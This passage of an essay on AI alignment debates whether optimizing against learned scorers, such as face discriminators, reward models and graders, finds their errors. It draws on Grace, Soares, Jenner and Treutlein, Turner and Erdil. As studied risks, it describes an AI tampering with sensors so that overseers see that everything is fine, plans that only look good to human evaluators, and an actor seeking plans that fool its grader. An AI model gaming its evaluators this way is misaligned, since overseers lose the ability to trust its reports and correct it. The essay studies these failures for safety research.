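That is a strong reply because it does not need a scorer that can withstand a determined search. It does need people to limit the scorer's influence. In classifier guidance, a classifier's gradient steers a diffusion model at each step, and users can increase the strength of this guidance. Ideally, this would sample in proportion to p(x) · c(x)ˢ, with s above 1 for stronger guidance. Raising s has the same effect as lowering α in the earlier reweighting formula, so exploits that are rare among ordinary samples can become common. Even a defender of the sampling view noted that increasing the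 scorer's influence in diffusion models that generate plans produces higher-scoring but less realistic plans.

Soares's defenders said that this reply changed the subject, because Soares was talking about AI systems powerful enough to reshape the world in pursuit of a goal, not about image generators. They added that the faces on Grace's chosen website come from a GAN, which has a discriminator, and that a search for the image the discriminator scores as most likely to be a face would probably find something horrifying. The answer was that people run that search only when they want such an image.

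This answer more or less agrees with Soares's prediction about maximizing, but leaves open whether anyone will need to maximize. The critics thought someone would, because reinforcement learning, which works by raising a score, can take a system beyond human performance, while sampling from human examples does not. One of them also predicted that a GAN would start producing strange faces if its developers froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. The other side proposed to keep retraining the scorer as the generator improves. The experiments on fooling images suggest that this helps only sometimes, since Nguyen and colleagues still found new fooling images for their digit classifier after 15 rounds of retraining.

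### Errors that are small on average

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that some small errors are harmless. Suppose that a learned utility function U′ is within ε of the true one, U, for every possible outcome. Let a be the best outcome under U and b the best under U′. Then

U(b) ≥ U′(b) − ε ≥ U′(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε.

Maximizing U′ therefore costs at most 2ε, no matter how powerful the search is.

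Training on typical examples gives no such guarantee, as the toy scorer's false peak illustrates. Jenner and Treutlein worry about rare but large errors like this. Their main example is an AI that tampers with sensors so that everything looks fine to the people watching. A reward model trained on human approval could score nearly every normal situation correctly and still give this tampering a high reward.

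They conclude that the face example shows only that AI can sample from an existing distribution. There are no examples of better-than-human performance to sample from. The obvious alternative is to optimize against a discriminator, but they say that with the AI systems of the time, the image that scored highest as a face was not a face.

In a recorded conversation with Fernandez, Ege Erdil made a similar argument about the harm from rare failures. A face generator that fails once in a million images is excellent, because its users can delete the bad image and retrain. But a million independent images would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one failure. If each output were a consequential action, a low failure rate would not limit the damage from a single failure. Erdil was less worried about AI than Grace was, but for other reasons.

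Fernandez had liked the essay's section on values but later saw another difference between faces and values. People recognize a face almost perfectly, but they often can't tell whether a plan will turn out well. Training on their judgments could therefore produce plans that only look good, and the trainers would not notice. This seems a more serious problem for Grace's analogy than the strange faces, because it would remain even if the AI learned people's judgments exactly.

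### Turner's case against optimizing evaluations

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks it is a mistake to build an agent that aims for high evaluations. Many proposals for safe AI have an actor that suggests plans and a grader that evaluates them. If the actor's only goal is a high grade, it will look for any plan that gets one, including plans that fool the grader. Improving the grader doesn't change this goal. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident that nobody would do so even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor.

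Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard. In the first case, he benefits from deceiving her. In the second, he might notice that his friends' talk about video games will distract him in class, and walk away. He still evaluates his options, but he has no reason to look for a plan that would trick him into rating it highly, since that would not get any work done.

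Turner objects to agents whose goal is the evaluation itself, and to any scheme that searches all possible plans, but not to every use of a scorer. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not what Turner calls a grader-optimizer. If the five ideas were independent samples, this would be best-of-5, which satisfies the cap on probability.

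Critics doubted that a capable planner could avoid the problem. Turner had sketched an agent that cares about diamonds, part of which changed plans so that an internal evaluator would predict more diamonds. One critic asked why this did not count as optimizing a grader, and Turner admitted to being somewhat confused about exactly where the distinction lay. Others pointed out that ruling out some plans still leaves a search over the rest. They added that people fall for scams and join cults even though they consider only a few plans at a time, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does. Turner answered that deliberate manipulation by other people causes most such cases, and that a sensible agent would avoid ways of searching that it expected to mislead it.

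One critic feared that an AI built to maximize would outcompete one that was not. Turner replied that exhaustive search is wasteful because the agent has to spend effort protecting its evaluations from its own search.

The critics are right that some search against an evaluation is hard to avoid, but not all searches are equally dangerous. A planner that compares five ideas from its usual repertoire is far less likely to find its evaluator's errors than one that searches everything. Still, if those errors are common, even a mild search will find them, as Ma and colleagues' selection among 96 ordinary images did. Turner also claims that an agent with the right values would avoid its own blind spots. Experiments with images can't test this claim because it depends on the agent's motives, and an image optimizer has no such motives.

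### What image experiments can answer

In much of the exchange, participants conflate predictions about sampling, maximizing over pixels, and maximizing within a generator. Experiments can test each separately.

Sampling can be tested by generating many faces and counting the bad ones. Grace was right that good generators rarely make gross errors. But this test measures how well the generator learned the distribution of faces, not how accurate any scorer would remain if images were optimized to score highly on it.

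When the search is over pixels, the result depends on the scorer. Searches against ordinary classifiers and CLIP mostly produce what Soares predicted, but Santurkar and colleagues got recognizable animals from a robust classifier. As *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes, robust training covers only changes up to a maximum size, and a search for the most face-like image can go much further than that from any training image. An experiment also can't prove that it has found the true maximum, so a search that ends on a normal face may have missed a stranger image with a higher score.

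Searching a generator's latent or noise space tends to keep images more realistic but still finds errors in the scorer. Soares's test is only whether the winning image looks human, so it can miss these errors. A search through a good face generator could pass this test every time while consistently making the faces younger or paler because the scorer overvalues these features.

### From faces to plans

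One defender of the sampling view argued that the danger in planning comes from on-manifold exploits, the equivalent of a realistic picture of a corpse when the user asked for a happy person. A generator of realistic plans would not remove these. In this view, unrealistic plans, the equivalent of grotesque faces, are the wrong thing to worry about because they would fail.

"Realistic" is also ambiguous when applied to a plan. It could mean that the plan resembles ones people have made before, or that it would work. A plan for curing a disease nobody knows how to treat could work without resembling any earlier plan. Erdil pointed out that a model trained only to imitate human actions can't come up with plans that people would never think of. The reply was that a planner could learn from simulated futures instead. But the simulator is also a learned model, and it is least reliable in situations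 unlike its training data, which is where many of the new plans would lead.

The cap on probability shows why novelty makes this harder. Suppose a generator produces the kind of plan we want once in a billion samples. To get such a plan half the time, we have to allow some plans to become at least 500 million times as likely. If harmful plans with high scores started with a probability of one in a trillion, the cap limits them to 1 in 2,000. If they were as common as the plans we want, the limit is 50 per cent, which gives no protection. A face generator avoids this difficulty because nearly all of its samples are already acceptable. Quantilizers have the same difficulty. Erdil added that a model of human behaviour would assign a fairly high probability to one very dangerous action, building an AI that maximizes expected utility.

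One commenter suggested an image experiment closer to this problem. Researchers would train a diffusion model on every kind of picture except those with faces, then use a classifier to guide it towards faces. The commenter predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get. FuseDream's failed search for a dog near a boat was a milder case of this difficulty. If the experiment did produce good faces, it would show that a generator can help with goals outside its training data. But the researchers could judge the faces by looking at them, and nobody can check an untried plan that way.
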